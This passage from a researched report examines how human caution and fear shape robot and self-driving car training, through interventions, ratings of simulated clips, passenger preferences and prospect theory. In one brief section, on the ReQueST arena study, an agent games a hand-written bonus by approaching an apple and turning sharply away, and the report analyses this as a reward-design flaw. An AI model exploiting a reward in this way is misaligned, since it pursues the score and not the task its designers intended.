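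In a test with four people, two simulated tasks and six training methods, Q-OIL did best, while RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. On real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. In a two-armed task, putting a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, the robot succeeded in 50% of attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the best competing method.

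### When something can break

Fear should matter more when mistakes are expensive. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, illustrate this with a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Their model gives the chance of an intervention as:

Φ(value of the person's own action − value she expects from the robot − c)

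Here c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ turns the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. Suppose c is 2 and the person expects to do better than the robot by 3 points with the glass jar and by 1 point with the plastic one. She then steps in 84% of the time for glass and 16% for plastic.

The model uses the move she expects from the robot, because she has to decide before she sees it. Someone who underestimates the robot will therefore step in too often, even if she knows exactly what the jar is worth. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people have an accurate idea of how the robot behaves, and they name this assumption as a limitation.

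The researchers tested the model with ten people supervising a real robot arm as it tried to fit a block through a hole. People intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, and the model predicted this better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions. But the study didn't vary the stakes, so the comparison between glass and plastic is still a thought experiment. The researchers add that people sometimes wait for the robot to fail in a way they can fix before they take over, which makes much more sense with a block and a hole than with a car.

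For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance systems, including a test version that could drive on city streets. Many said they took over before the car had finished a manoeuvre because they felt uneasy or unsafe, or didn't trust the car. One driver, describing left turns through gaps in oncoming traffic, said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". Another, who had feared a head-on collision, said of the car, "I think that it would have corrected itself".

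Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. But a driver who thinks the car will probably manage can still be right to take over, because a takeover has almost no downside for her and a collision could kill her. The problem arises if a training method later treats her decision as proof that the car was about to crash.

The same drivers also took over because they were in a hurry, were embarrassed by the car's behaviour, or enjoyed driving. Some found the car too slow and careful. An agent that learned to avoid all takeovers equally would get conflicting signals about how to drive. The interviews can't show how common each motive was on the road. The researchers found the drivers through online communities for Tesla owners, and most were men. They also didn't test what any agent would learn from these takeovers.

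Developers have trained real machines on such interventions. *LaND* (2020) describes a pavement robot that learned to predict which actions would make its human monitor switch off its autonomy, and to avoid them. It handled parked bicycles, dense foliage and sharp turns, and outperformed robots trained by other methods. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), people often took over from a real vehicle at first, when it was driving almost at random, but after 80,000 steps it completed its route without help. Both machines kept moving, so learning from interventions does not always teach an agent to stay still.

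Supervisors also seem to respond to how well the driver is doing. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans, 2025) analysed over 14,000 km of real-road driving by 25 people learning to control a car remotely, with a safety driver on board. The safety drivers stepped in significantly less often as the remote drivers gained experience over their first 400 km. The obvious explanation is that the remote drivers improved, but the safety drivers may also have come to trust them, and either change could produce the same decline in interventions.

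Equipment can also cause hesitation. *ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG Robotics, describes operators who take over a humanoid robot by moving their own bodies. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull a hand back at first, because their posture doesn't quite match the robot's and they can't feel what it is touching. When the researchers trained a robot to copy these takeovers, it became hesitant too, and did worse than a robot trained only on demonstrations.

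Their own method learns to tell useful actions from wasted ones and puts less weight on the awkward start of each takeover. Over three rounds of training, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

To judge whether a supervisor is too careful, researchers need to know what would have happened if she had done nothing, but they can't observe that once she intervenes. In a simulator, they can save the scene at each takeover and let the agent continue from there many times. If it crashed in 2 out of 100 continuations, then 98 of 100 such takeovers would have prevented no crash. She might still have been right to step in, depending on how bad the two crashes were and how much harm each interruption did.

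## Agents taught about a cliff edge by people who explored it for them

Someone supervising an agent in the real world has to let it get close to danger before knowing whether to stop it. Practising in a simulator would be safer, but most real places don't have one. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that learns a simulator from recordings. A person then rates behaviour that happens only in this simulator, so the agent can learn about a danger without running into it.

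The original tests of the method used simulated raters. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried it with real people, in a 3D arena without walls where the agent could fall off the side.

### Three apples and an open edge

The agent's task was to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. An attempt lasted up to 900 time steps, or about 15 seconds, and ended early if the agent fell or ate the apple behind the gate.

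Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each. The researchers told them to go everywhere, including the edges, and to take great care not to fall. They used the recordings, about 15,000 attempts, to train the simulator, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see after each move.

Next, a contractor watched short clips from the simulator and drew a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve's height was 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple and 10 for one within reach. If the agent came too close to the edge, the contractor had to draw −10 immediately, even if an apple was nearby. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves, then searched for behaviour that it scored very high or very low and asked for ratings of that too, which helped expose its mistakes. The rating took ten hours in total.

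The agent then planned by generating 128 random sequences of 100 moves, predicting the result of each with the simulator and scoring it with the reward model. It carried out the first 50 moves of the highest-scoring sequence and planned again.

Only the contractors fell during training, and they had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than an ordinary learner. Even in the best case, the ordinary learner fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. It gained 1 point for an apple and lost 1 for a fall. When the researchers raised the penalty to 5 or 10 points, its training never settled on a good policy. They don't report what it did, but a single fall then lost it more points than all three apples could earn, so it would have been hard to do better than standing still.

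### The missing apple

Once trained, the ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while the ordinary learner ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half its attempts.

The results don't show that the ReQueST agent gave up an apple to stay away from the edge. The two open apples always appeared near the gate, and in the larger arenas the edge was further from them. Rahtz and colleagues do not report which apple the agent missed. The agent may not have avoided any apple, because eating the one behind the gate ended the attempt, even if others were left.

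The researchers blame technical faults rather than caution. The simulator's images were often blurry, and apples shimmered in and out of view. This made the clips hard to rate and was probably the main cause of the reward model's errors. In one attempt, the agent turned away from a visible apple. It had generated a plan that led to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

A bonus that the researchers wrote themselves was also flawed. The curves rewarded the agent for being near an apple, so it would have done best to walk up to one and stay there. To prevent this, the researchers added 100 points whenever the predicted reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This usually meant that the agent had eaten an apple, but it sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. As written, the rule would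 also encourage recklessness, because it would reward the agent for walking past an apple to the edge, where the predicted reward drops to −1.

The ratings contained some deliberate caution. The instructions said avoiding the edge mattered more than eating apples, and they allowed no height between 0 and −10. But the rater still had to decide how close was too close, so a nervous rater might have kept the agent further from the edge than a relaxed one.

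### Places nobody has explored

The explorers' caution could also make the agent cautious, even if no rater marked the edge as dangerous. If the explorers had been afraid of the edge and stayed well away from it, the simulator would have had no examples of what the agent sees there, so its predictions would probably have been blurry. Raters were instructed to draw 0 when a clip was too blurry to follow, and to ignore an apple if they couldn't tell whether it was there. A clearly visible apple earned up to 10, but one in the unexplored area might earn nothing, so the agent would have no reason to fetch it.

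This is an inference from the instructions, not a finding. The real explorers were told to visit the edges. In the closest test, the researchers discarded every recording with a fall and repeated the procedure with new ratings. The trained agent's safety did not change significantly. But the remaining recordings could still show the edge, and raters still gave −10 for going near it, so the agent didn't need an example of a fall to learn to stay away.

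Missing data can just as easily make an agent reckless. Leike and Reddy built a flat world with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. Agents trained with earlier methods started close to the goal, found it at once and never learned about the trap. When they later started near the trap, they crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of attempts. An agent trained with ReQueST, which generated clips of unfamiliar and low-scoring situations for simulated raters, learned to avoid the trap completely.

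The simulator can also be wrong about places it has no data on. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simulator on recordings in which a car never entered a certain danger zone. When they simulated a car driving in, the predicted images showed it jumping to a safe spot. To address this, they train several predictors and count a move as a failure if the predictions of its result differ too much. This added rule makes the agent avoid unexplored places, and the designers control how much the predictions can differ.

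The robot at the cliff edge could take the short route or avoid it. Suppose the explorers never took that route, and five predictors estimate the chance of a fall on it at 0%, 0%, 1%, 1% and 8%.

Average estimate, 2%: −12 − (0.02 × 100) = −14

Worst estimate, 8%: −12 − (0.08 × 100) = −20

The detour is worth −15. A robot that uses the average takes the short route, while one that uses the worst estimate takes the detour.

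Explorers who refuse to risk a fall can't collect the data that would show the cliff route is worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below the break-even point of 3%, they would need to cross safely 99 times in a row, since 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. If the true risk is 1%, they have only a 37% chance of doing so (0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37).

Some dangers also have no edge that people can approach safely. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is almost nothing between a safe cup and a broken one. They suggest that people could sometimes practise with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator's predictions will carry over to porcelain ones.

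Exploring once may not be enough either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey that covers learned simulators, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations the policy reaches only after it has changed. One system it describes feeds the new policy's experience back into the simulator.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust a robot's caution to the accuracy of its simulator. At each step, the robot compares the predicted situation with what it observes, then judges its next move by the worst situation within a certain margin of the prediction. The margin starts at its maximum, when data is scarce, then shrinks or grows depending on the errors. Unlike McDuff and Kapoor's fear signal, which faded by a fixed formula, this caution eases only if the predictions prove accurate. In simulated and physical tests,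 the method reduced failures while still letting robots finish their tasks.

But the errors come from ground the robot has already covered. In one test, the margin grew when a simulated car entered a slippery patch, early enough for the car to avoid an obstacle. On the cliff, accurate predictions in the field might shrink the margin just before the robot reached a path that nobody had explored.

### How close is too close

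Drawing a rating for every moment is a lot of work. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) replaced these ratings with comparisons between simulated clips. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) added questions about safety. Their rater watches two clips of a car on a track and says whether each is safe, which mainly means staying off the grass. If both are safe, the rater also says which is better.

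The answers become training labels. A preference between two safe clips usually counts as 0.75, meaning that the reward model should give the preferred clip a 75% chance of winning. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score that fits each label is:

Label of 0.75: ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1

Label of 1: no finite difference is large enough

Training therefore pushes the scores of safe and unsafe clips further apart for as long as it continues, even if the rater was only mildly worried about the grass. As with the driver's pulse, the designers decide how much the rater's caution counts.

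The car trained this way spent less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons. It also slowed down for bends, and it scored significantly lower than a car trained on comparisons that allowed ties (p = 0.0058). On very sharp bends, it usually tried to stay on the road even if it had to stop. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that such a car would suit a city centre better than a race.

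The researchers also had a second rater answer the same questions, and this rater treated most borderline clips at the edge of the road as safe, while the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second rater's answers approached the edge slightly more often, but it stayed off the grass and scored about the same. This is a rare example of an agent's behaviour reflecting its rater's safety margin. However, the researchers noticed the difference but did not measure it, and there is no evidence that fear made the first rater stricter.

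The same study provides some evidence on missing data. With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the simulator could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car trained with the safety questions drove nearly as well as before. With ten drives, the car could hardly drive. The shortage made it less competent but not obviously more cautious.

### Judging a first step by how it ends

If a trainer sees only the robot's first step towards a cliff, she has to imagine what happens next. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, propose showing her longer and longer clips. Their method is loosely based on raising children, and they call the trainer a parent.

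At the start, the agent follows the parent closely. In unfamiliar surroundings, it pauses and offers two possible moves, and she can choose one or reject both. Unlike the Atari supervisor, who had to watch every move, the parent only has to answer when the agent asks. The chance that it asks is pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question, and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten questions.

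The agent trains its policy to predict the parent's choices directly, so it doesn't keep experimenting with moves she has rejected. This protects the agent early on, but it can also copy her mistakes. Frye and Feige therefore add a process called maturation, in which the parent compares recorded clips that start from the same situation with different first moves. The clips are one move long at first, then two, then three. In each longer clip, the agent is learning only the first move and chooses the rest with policies it learned from shorter clips. The parent only needs to recognise which result is better and can do so without understanding the agent's strategy.

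In a world without chance, the parent's score for a clip comes down to two parts: the reward she sees in it and the reward she expects afterwards. As the clip gets longer, what she sees replaces more of what she expects. Take the trainer who believes that the short route has a 4% chance of a fall, which adds an expected penalty of 4 points. If she spreads that worry evenly over the 12 steps, then after watching T steps without a fall she values the route at:

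−12 − 4 × (12 − T) / 12

| Steps shown | Her value for the short route | Her value for the detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −15.7 | −15 |
| 3 | −15 | −15 |
| 6 | −14 | −15 |
| 12 | −12 | −15 |

After one step she prefers the detour, but after more than three she prefers the short route.

Longer clips can also lead her to drop a justified fear, because a clip of a safe crossing doesn't show the risk. If the path is crumbling and the risk is 4%, 96 out of 100 crossings will still end safely. She would prefer the short route in nearly every comparison, so the robot would learn to take it even though it is the worse route. Frye and Feige prove that maturation leads towards the best policy, but their proof assumes perfect feedback and a world without chance.

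Their experiments replaced the human parent with a program that also gave perfect feedback. In one gridworld, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Training method | Deaths before learning the best policy | Questions to the parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 |
| Parent compares past moves only | 47 | 51 |
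| Agent also asks first, p = 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| Agent also asks first, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 |

Every clip was one move long, so longer clips did not contribute to this result. The most careful agent learned the task entirely by asking first.

Frye and Feige tested longer clips in a garden, where the agent had ten steps to water as many dry plants as it could. The parent's strategy of walking clockwise around the garden watered about two plants. After training on clips of up to four moves, the agent did nearly as well as an ordinary learner, which watered more than five. The agent had improved on its parent's strategy, but that strategy was not motivated by fear, and no clip began with an alarming step.

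Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a hint of how real people judge such steps. Their clips were 20 steps long, and people judged clips less favorably when the car approached an obstacle from a distance, even if it hit nothing before the clip ended. The researchers think this wariness helped make the car safer. They did not try longer clips of the same approaches, which would have shown whether the ratings improved once people saw the car steer around the obstacle.

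## Passengers who want a more cautious car than they drive

Unlike people who rate clips of a car from outside, a passenger judges it from inside, and she may want it to drive more cautiously than she does. Engineers who want to personalise a self-driving car often record how its owner drives and infer her preferences from that, which assumes that she wants to ride the way she drives. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* by giving people rides that replicated their own driving.

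### Four cars and a hidden replay

Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simple simulator with a screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, they rode through parts of the route as passengers in four self-driving cars. One car repeated the passenger's own driving and another repeated a different participant's. The other two drove in styles the researchers had recorded, one aggressive and one defensive. None of the students knew about the replay, which the researchers disguised by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

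The passengers rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own. Basu and colleagues also gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

On average, people's favourite style was more defensive than their own (t = −2.58, p = .0121), but the difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks. In one, the car changed lanes around a slow vehicle while another car approached fast in the new lane. In the other, it stopped at a traffic light and then turned left. In a simpler lane change, the average favourite was more aggressive than people's own driving. One passenger complained that a car had left too much room, without knowing that it was copying their own driving.

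The evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests. Six of the fifteen gave their own style the top rating, or a joint top rating, in every task. The statistical test treated each person's favourites in the four tasks as independent, although someone cautious in one task is probably cautious in the others. The passengers could also choose among only four styles, so the study can't show how much caution they would ideally have wanted.

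People were poor at recognising their own driving. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to identify it. Yet 80% to 93% preferred whichever style they thought was closest to theirs. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they believed was their own (r = .86), while their belief correlated only weakly with how they really drove (r = .40). Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that each relationship accounts for:

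Belief and preference: 0.86² ≈ 74%

Real driving and belief: 0.40² = 16%

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But what people want could also shape how they think they drive. The passengers answered questions about both for the same rides, so someone who enjoyed a ride may have assumed that she drives like that too.

### One person, two different cars

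If these results hold, a car trained to earn high ratings from a passenger will be more cautious than one trained to copy that same person's driving. Basu and colleagues did not train either kind of car, so this is a prediction.

The cliff example shows how the two could come apart. Suppose the trainer stumbles on 4 of every 100 walks along the cliff but catches herself three times out of four, which leaves a 1% chance of a fall. Now suppose the robot carries her. She can no longer catch herself, so she may count every stumble as a fall:

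Walking: −12 − (0.01 × 100) = −13

Riding: −12 − (0.04 × 100) = −16

The detour is worth −15. A robot trained on her demonstration would therefore learn to take the short route, while one trained on her ratings would learn to take the detour. Her ratings are mistaken if the robot recovers from stumbles as well as she does. If it can't recover at all, her ratings are right, and copying her walk would be dangerous.

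A passenger experiences a risky moment before she knows how it ends, unlike a trainer who compares finished runs. The caution in a trainer's ratings may therefore depend on whether she is riding in the car when she gives them.

Basu's dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, replaces demonstrations with pairs of drives and asks people which they prefer and why. In simulations and user studies, comparisons with reasons captured people's preferences more accurately than comparisons alone. The reasons might also help designers work out where the caution came from, since "that turn made me feel sick" and "I thought we would hit the truck" call for different corrections.

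### Giving up the wheel

Basu and colleagues connect their result to a finding by Horswill and McKenna (1999) that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control of the car. A driver closing in on the car ahead knows that she has seen it and is about to brake. The gap looks riskier to her passenger, who doesn't know this and can't brake if the driver doesn't.

Lack of control can also be unpleasant in itself. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had ridden in driverless taxis in Chinese cities. One described "a sense of helplessness" at being unable to step in if something went wrong. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a participant judging a driving scene wrote, "I feel safe, but i prefer to take over". This participant already felt safe, so better information about the car's safety record would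 not have removed the preference.

The same study found no significant link between how people drive, including the risks they take, and how much they trust self-driving cars, so someone who takes risks when driving may still be a wary passenger.

Still, Basu and colleagues did not isolate lack of control as the cause. Riding differs from driving in other ways. For example, a passenger doesn't know exactly when the next turn will begin, so she can't brace for it and might prefer a gentler car even if she isn't afraid. A better test would put everyone in the passenger's seat and give half of them a working brake pedal. If the people with a pedal accepted smaller gaps in traffic than the people without one, lack of control would be the likely explanation.

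### Cautious or just steady?

For *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a much more realistic simulator, with a complete car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 steered along a digital copy of a winding country road while a program controlled the speed. The researchers secretly recorded their steering.

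The participants then experienced four driving styles as passengers, in both dry and rainy conditions. The passive style took bends gently and moved aside for oncoming trucks, while the sporty style cut corners. The third style kept to the centre of the lane, and the fourth replayed the passenger's own steering.

| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
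| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

The passive style scored significantly higher than the replay on all three measures. Only 18% of the passengers clearly recognised their own driving.

The centre-of-the-lane style also scored higher on average than the replay, even though it wasn't especially cautious: the researchers based its acceleration limits on those of an average driver. Passengers considered it significantly more reliable than the replay. They may have disliked the replay partly because it reproduced their own unsteady steering in an unfamiliar simulator, not just because it was bold.

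Passengers' reactions to oncoming trucks are better evidence that people wanted caution. The passive car was designed to drive about 20 centimetres from the centre of its lane, on the side away from the truck, as a truck passed. Its passengers were about as relaxed then as when the opposite lane was empty, whereas passengers in the replay became less relaxed. Only 15% of participants clearly noticed a difference in how the cars reacted to oncoming traffic. A car could therefore learn from ratings to leave more room for trucks even if its passengers never thought to ask.

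Haselberger and colleagues note that earlier studies had conflicting findings on whether people like their own driving style best. They suggest that preferences may shift towards more aggressive driving as people come to trust the technology.

### Trust and experience

Surveys offer some evidence that passengers want a car to drive more cautiously than they do. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian of Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). The average was 0.482 for people's own driving and 0.381 for the car. The gap was wider among women (0.470 and 0.336) than among men (0.497 and 0.439).

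These respondents described their own driving from memory, so the survey compares how they want the car to drive with how they believe they drive. In Basu and colleagues' study, those two were nearly the same. Trust may explain why the results differ. Basu's passengers had just experienced the rides, while the survey asked people to imagine a car that many of them distrusted. Respondents who at least somewhat trusted self-driving cars showed no significant gap between the driving they wanted and the driving they described as their own.

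In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) found a similar pattern among 103 French speakers who read short descriptions of journeys. On average, they wanted a partly automated car to go slightly slower than they would drive themselves. The least trusting participants wanted a slower car, while the most trusting wanted it to go at nearly their own speed.

If riding in driverless cars builds trust, and trusting passengers want less extra caution, the preference for a cautious car should fade with experience. No study found for this report tests this by asking the same riders about their preferred driving style over time. JD Power (2024) found that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with 20% of people who had not. But people who already trusted the technology were probably more willing to ride,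 so the experience of riding may not explain the whole gap.

A survey from the year before partly avoids this problem, because it asked riders how their trust had changed during a ride. According to AutoInformed, 47% said their trust had grown and only 2% said it had fallen. But a rider can trust a car more without wanting it to drive faster.

The choice of raters could greatly affect how cautiously the car drives. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. A reward model trained on their ratings might produce a much more cautious car than one trained on regular riders' ratings. If designers collected ratings only from people on their first ride, the car might still drive the way nervous newcomers prefer long after its passengers had got used to it.

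### What riders of driverless taxis say

Deng and He's interviews from late 2025 show that a cautious car isn't always comfortable. Several riders complained that their taxi gave way too readily, and one recalled it standing still for more than 30 minutes. Other drivers took advantage of its caution by cutting in, which made it brake hard. A passenger who gives low ratings for hard braking might therefore want a less cautious car, although a designer could easily conclude that she wants a more cautious one.

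Other riders liked the caution. One found slow driving reassuring after late-night trips with human drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights. Another expected the car to be "relatively conservative and well-behaved" and was shocked when it suddenly cut in front of someone.

A rider with more than 100 trips said his early worries had eased, but those worries were about the car losing power or signal, not about how boldly it drove. All 18 riders were between 19 and 29, so the interviews provide little evidence about older passengers.

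Preferences also changed with the journey. One rider wanted to be able to tell the car to hurry when he was late and to drive smoothly when he was with an elderly or pregnant passenger. Another suggested that the car adjust its driving to the passenger's heart rate or blood pressure, with her consent, which resembles the reward that McDuff and Kapoor built from drivers' pulses.

One woman preferred not to have a speed setting because she thought she would be responsible if she chose a higher speed and the car crashed. Fear of blame could make a passenger ask for a slower car than she would like, even if she judged the danger correctly.

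### Waymo's more assertive cars

At least one operator has deliberately made its cars less cautious. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company needed the change to expand its service in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The cars can now, for example, cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

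One frequent passenger used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough, and she was once stuck in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there, though they sometimes startle her by driving so close to other vehicles. Her case fits the idea that experienced riders accept bolder driving, but the cars' driving also changed.

Neither Bindley's article nor her public radio interview, WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), attributes the cars' earlier politeness to passengers' ratings. Waymo's change therefore shows that an operator can find a car too cautious, but it doesn't show that the car got its caution from people.

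It is hard to tell how the change to more assertive driving affected safety, because Waymo was also updating its software in other ways and expanding its service. Its reported figures show no sign that serious crashes became more common. In December 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. By September 2026 its figure for serious crashes was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

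Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California later banned the cars from freeways, in November 2026, after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. The company then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update. Hogan blames the incidents on the cars' difficulty with unfamiliar situations and does not mention the assertive driving.

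The change has not ended complaints about stopping either. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that some riders of driverless taxis still experience sudden stops.

### Comfort for one person, delay for others

A passenger can reasonably want comfort. If she knows the true risk and still prefers a gentler ride, a car that provides it serves her well, even if it arrives a few minutes later. Her ratings are a better guide to this preference than her driving, because they reflect her experience as a passenger.

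However, her ratings don't account for the people outside the car. Suppose a car waits an extra 20 seconds for a larger gap in traffic, and its passenger values the added comfort as much as 30 seconds of her time. Five cars with one person each are waiting behind her.

Benefit to the passenger: 30 − 20 = 10 seconds

Benefit to everyone: 30 − 20 − (5 × 20) = −90 seconds

A reward model trained on her ratings would favour waiting. She may be fully informed and still endorse the delay, so the model's caution does not distort her preferences. The problem is that the people behind her had no say in the training.

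Too much caution may also endanger passengers. One rider Deng and He interviewed described a taxi that stopped in the middle of the road for what looked like a windblown bag. A driver behind might not expect that, although the interviews don't show how often such stops lead to crashes.

Bold driving can also make things worse for people outside the car. Bindley interviewed a pedestrian who was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. A passenger in a hurry might have given that car a high rating. Passengers can judge how smoothly a car brakes and turns, but designers also need evidence from the people around the car to decide how long it should wait for a gap or how much room it should leave a pedestrian.

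## Drivers at a yellow light, and how to tell caution from error

A self-driving car also has to predict how cautious other drivers will be. Suppose it is waiting to turn left when the light turns yellow for an oncoming driver. If she stops, the car can turn, but if she speeds up to beat the light, turning could cause a crash. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people what they would do as the oncoming driver.

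The participants imagined they were returning a rental car. If they ran a red light, they would get a $500 ticket, and if they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The light had either a 95% chance of turning red, which made stopping the better bet, or a 5% chance, which made accelerating better. Some questions stated the chance. Others described what had happened to earlier drivers, for example that the light had turned red for 19 of the 380 who accelerated, and some gave no figure. People had eight seconds to answer some questions and as long as they liked for others.

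In every version, more people stopped than accelerated, even when the light turned red only 5% of the time. When the researchers made one option much better than the other, people chose it in 93% of trials, so they were not answering at random.

Stopping at the 5% light was a mistake only if the payoffs in the question were all that mattered to participants. Some may have disliked breaking the law or imagined a collision, and the $500 ticket doesn't account for either.

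### Two models of a cautious driver

Robots often predict people with the noisily rational model, which assumes that people usually pick the best option but sometimes slip:

P(a) = exp(θ × R(a)) / (sum of exp(θ × R) over all the options)

Here R(a) is the expected reward of option a, and θ measures the person's reliability, like β in the opening section's formula. The model gives the better of two options a probability of at least half, so no value of θ makes it predict that most people will stop when accelerating has the higher expected reward.

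Kwon and colleagues compared this model with Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, which changes both the outcomes and their chances. It measures each outcome x as a gain or a loss from some reference point and gives it a felt value:

Gains: v(x) = x^α

Losses: v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β

When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 represents loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ.

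The theory also replaces each chance p with a weight:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

When δ = 1, the weight equals the true chance. A lower δ inflates small chances and shrinks large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimate for losses was 0.69, which gives a 5% chance a weight of about 11%. A 5% chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, but to this driver it feels like $56. If the fine for lateness were $40, she would stop, although accelerating would be cheaper on average.

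"Cumulative" refers to how the theory handles more than two outcomes. Suppose a 1% chance of a fall is split into ten slightly different falls, each with a 0.1% chance. Weighting each one separately would give them a total weight of about 8%, twice that of a single fall with a 1% chance, although the danger is the same. As *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) explains, the cumulative version avoids such problems by ranking the outcomes and weighting the chance of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as each one. The most extreme outcomes gain the most weight. In an example from *Humanline* (2025), a gamble pays $100 with a 20% chance and $50 with a 60% chance, and these outcomes receive weights of 30% and 50%.

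The same formula is enough to send the robot in the cliff example on the detour:

w(0.01) = 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.04

So the trainer in that example, who treats a 1% chance as 4%, weights the chance of a loss the way Tversky and Kahneman found to be typical. Adding their curve for losses brings the values of the two routes closer, because it shrinks a large loss more than a small one, but she still prefers the detour. Loss aversion doesn't affect her choice, because both routes are losses when measured from zero, so λ multiplies both values equally.

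When Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers, the prospect-theory model matched them significantly better overall, entirely because of the 5% light. At the 95% light, where most people made the better bet, the two models did about equally well. According to the fitted prospect-theory model, people at the 5% light overestimated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it. In a simulation of reckless drivers, most of whom tried to beat the 95% light, only the prospect-theory model could predict their choices.

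### A tower that might collapse

In a second test, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average. The researchers told 50 people online about the points and showed them videos in which all five stable towers stood and four of the five unstable ones fell. A large majority chose the stable tower.

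After ten practice rounds, ten other people then built towers with the real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it predicted they would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup they wanted. When it used prospect theory, it kept out of their way, and the pairs finished significantly faster.

This is useful evidence that a robot works better with people when it expects them to be cautious. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimates predict the opposite choice. Their exponent for gains, 0.61, turns a 20% chance of winning into about 26%, which makes the unstable tower look better than it is. The prediction reverses if people see the sure 20 points as already theirs, because a collapse then counts as a loss. Kwon and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting the theory's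 parameters to people's choices, but they acknowledge that a model with so many parameters can overfit when data is scarce.

The better bet was also only one point better, and a participant who was annoyed by watching a tower collapse could easily have been willing to give up more than a point to avoid it.

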